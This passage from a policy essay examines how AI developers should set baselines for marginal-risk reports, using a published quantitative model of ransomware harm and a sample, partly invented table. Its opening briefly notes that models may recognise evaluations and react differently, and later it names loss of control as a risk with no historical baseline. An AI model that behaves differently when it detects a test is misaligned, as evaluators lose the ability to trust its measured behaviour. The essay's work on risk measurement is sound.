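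The effect of test awareness also cancels out if both models recognise tests equally often and react alike, which is unlikely if one is much more capable. Chen and colleagues add that comparisons that rely on how far two systems agree may be invalid if one has learned from the other's data. This may well be true of two models from the same company.

The errors are most alike when a company tests a flagship model and its smaller version in the same weeks, with the same staff, tools and questions. Comparing this month's results for a new model with 2024 results for an old one involves the least similar errors, but a company that has kept the old model can run the new tests on both.

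## What would a sounder baseline for AI model reports contain?

A Model Report needs a baseline that shows how much danger existed before the newer model arrived, because even a perfect comparison of two models would not show this. Several proposals for such a baseline exist, some requiring almost no resources and others a great deal.

### The proposals and their costs

The easiest improvement is to name the baseline, as Alaga and Chen recommend in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They also advise companies to prepare to reduce the total risk. Preparing could be very hard, because a company would need a plan for restricting its own models before it knew whether its rivals would restrict theirs.

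*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends a comparison with what people can do without AI. It accepts that comparing a model with others on the market may also inform a company's release decision, but opposes relying on that comparison alone. It also suggests that a company check whether the upper end of its estimate, not just the average, is below the limit. If the range overlaps the limit, the company should run a larger study. These studies are demanding because they need either volunteers who work without AI or a lot of experts' time.

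Reporting absolute and marginal risk side by side, as Anthropic's policy has required since 2026, would add little work for signatories of the Code, because they must already estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk.

A company could also keep the same reference model for a set period, such as two years, instead of updating it after each release. It would have to store the old model and run every new test on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) discusses a stricter version, in which a developer permanently fixes its standard at one date, such as 2023. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warned that this could hold back careful developers if their rivals were less careful. But it also warned that a moving baseline could lead to gradual "risk creep", and that one irresponsible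 developer could shift the baseline for everyone.

The most ambitious idea is for a public body to track the total risk across companies. Williams and colleagues mention a regulator or other monitoring body only in passing and don't work out how it would do this.

In June 2025 the Forum called the choice of baseline an open question and thought common industry practices would help. It described one approach in which developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the field's current level and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop a company from falling behind the field, but would not help if the whole field's standards were too low. The first review of the Code, due by summer 2027, would be a good occasion to settle which baseline to use.

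### Ransomware without AI

Estimating how much harm criminals would do without AI is difficult but possible. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did it for nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and several of the other researchers work at SaferAI, the organisation that Campos founded. They calculated each risk by multiplying four numbers:

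yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people rent ransomware from larger gangs. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws in internet-facing software. They copy each firm's data before locking it, so that they can also threaten to publish it.

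Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so the researchers estimated it from a larger number. Based partly on the size of LockBit, once the leading ransomware gang, they assumed that 700 individuals and groups rent ransomware, and that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the groups attack firms of this size, 40% of those both copy and lock the data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups.

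They estimated 150 attempts a year from a group's available working time, 350 from the record of past victims, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together. They chose 200, relying mainly on working time.

An attack has nine steps that can fail, from getting in (60% likely to succeed) to locking the files (80%). Multiplying all nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is $550,000. So the baseline, with the harm rounded down, is:

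10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That is 128 successful attacks a year. As a check, the researchers scaled up the groups' ransom income to everyone who rents ransomware and got about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024, so the estimate is roughly the right size.

It is still very rough. The plausible number of groups runs from 1 to 40. Two of the three estimates of attempts also assume that 10% of attacks succeed. At the 6.4% the researchers later calculated, those estimates would be about 550 and 625 instead of 350 and 400. But the researchers published every step, so readers can find such problems, which they could not do with a Model Report that called the risk "moderate".

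A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025) sent one expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who might have missed subtler errors.

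### The change AI brings

The researchers then asked how each number would change if criminals had AI. Nine cybersecurity experts looked at tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they estimated what the number would be if criminals had a model that could solve that task and all the easier ones. This took about 50 estimates per expert for the ransomware scenario alone. The researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and used only these simulated experts for the other eight scenarios.

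The simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware included these:

| | Without AI | With the best AI of autumn 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

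Anthropic has since described Cybench as saturated, so for that benchmark the last column is closer to the situation in late 2026.

With the AI of 2025, the most likely total harm was $103 million a year, compared with $102 million without AI, but the two totals come from different methods. The baseline is the product of best guesses, while the total with AI is the most common result of 100,000 random draws from the simulated experts' ranges. Murray and colleagues compared averages with averages and found that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one. A company that mixed the methods could report that AI added almost nothing. A developer who adjusts only one of the two forecasts for a road makes much the same mistake.

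The decreases in the other two scenarios, with more skilled attackers or larger targets, are also doubtful. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which alone lowered the average. For ransomware against smaller firms, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

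The range matters more here than the most likely figure. The simulated experts' total for the AI of 2025 ranges from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. If the limit were $1 billion, the most likely figure would fall within it but the upper end would exceed it, so the Berkeley paper's rule would require the company to do more work. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

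### Risks that start at zero

Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline of this kind. In a world without AI, the risk of an AI escaping human control is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. This doesn't help to estimate the risk, because there are no records of past events to base an estimate on.

Some new kinds of misuse present the same difficulty. If amateur hackers never attack the control systems of uranium plants today, the baseline is zero attempts, and an expert who estimates that AI will multiply attempts by ten still gets zero. The company has to estimate directly how many amateurs would try once AI made such attacks possible, which is harder.

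### A sample baseline section

Suppose a company has to report how its new model would affect ransomware attacks on firms of this size. A baseline section modelled on Annex IV might contain the following figures for the coming year. The first is the 128 attacks from the ransomware baseline, rounded. The others, including the ranges, are invented.

| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Plausible range |
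|---|---|---|
| Criminals have no AI | 130 | 20–800 |
| Present level, with the models already released | 200 | 40–1,000 |
| Coming year without the new model | 220 | 40–1,200 |
| Coming year with the new model | 250 | 50–1,300 |
| **Added by the new model** | **30** | **10–90** |
| Coming year with the new model and rivals' expected releases | 300 | 60–2,000 |

The second and third rows correspond to the baseline scenario and the future baseline in an EIA report. Without the new model, attacks rise from 200 to 220 because more criminals learn to use the models they already have.

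The third row leaves out models that rivals have not yet released, so the company can't make its own model look harmless by predicting many such releases. Rivals' expected releases count only in the last row, where they increase the total the company has to report, as other projects do under the EIA rule on cumulative effects.

As with the two forecasts for the planned road, most of the unknowns cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from the other. The company can therefore be fairly sure that its model adds fewer than 100 attacks a year, even if it has little idea whether the total will be 50 or 1,300.

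A company that published only the 30 attacks its model adds would leave out the 90 that other AI adds compared with a world without AI. No single company would have to answer for those 90. The AI Office needs that figure to decide whether to act on the whole market or on one model.

The company would also need to include a page or two on its forecasting methods and the main uncertainties, as in an EIA report. It should give the date of its data and the version of each model it counted, and say what would make it revise the figures. For loss of control, the first row would be zero, and the company would have to explain the rest without historical records.

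### Keeping the baseline up to date

A world without AI gets harder to reconstruct every year. Even the ransomware baseline isn't strictly free of AI, since much of its data comes from the two or three years before the study. Murray and colleagues assumed that AI gave criminals negligible help in that period, and pointed out that as late as May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. Nobody could make that assumption about data from 2026. Trials with volunteers have a similar problem, because they usually compare AI with internet search, and search engines now give AI-written answers.

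This is a good reason to build the baseline soon and keep it. A baseline without AI is the same whichever company's model is being assessed, so one set of estimates could serve the whole industry. The AI Office could commission those estimates so that companies no longer choose their own baseline.

A stored baseline also goes out of date for reasons unrelated to AI, an objection raised by the Frontier Model Forum. Surveys by the security company Sophos found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. If a company compared AI-assisted attacks in 2025 with unassisted ones in 2024, AI might appear to have reduced ransom payments.

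A sounder baseline would fix only criminals' AI, keeping it at the level of 2023. Each year, someone would update the ransom payments, the number of gangs and the quality of firms' defences. The effects of AI can't be separated perfectly from these other changes, because a firm may have bought better defences in response to criminals' use of AI. The ransomware model leaves out such responses. A fixed reference model needs less upkeep, but the company should replace it when the two years are over, and only with a model that outside evaluators have tested.

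The hardest objection to answer is that no company can measure the risk from the whole field, because it doesn't know what its rivals will release or how criminals use those rivals' models. But a public body could supply every row of the table that doesn't involve the new model, and the company would estimate only what its own model adds. The public body could then work out the combined total from all the companies' reports.

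That body would need better data than anyone has now. New rules in the EU and some American states require companies to report AI incidents, but *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) warns that a basic measurement problem could undermine them. Incident counts usually lack figures on how much people used each model. Companies have those figures, and the AI Office could ask for them.

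A sounder baseline would also take a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to find nine who would take part, and a study like theirs takes weeks or months for each scenario. Simulated experts are much cheaper, but they gave lower estimates of risk than human experts in the one scenario where the researchers could compare the two. The AI Office could start with two or three scenarios for each of the Code's four named risks and use human experts for all of them.

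The Forum's worry that careful developers will fall behind applies much less to reporting than to fixed safety limits, because a company that publishes all six rows can still release its model if its criteria allow it.
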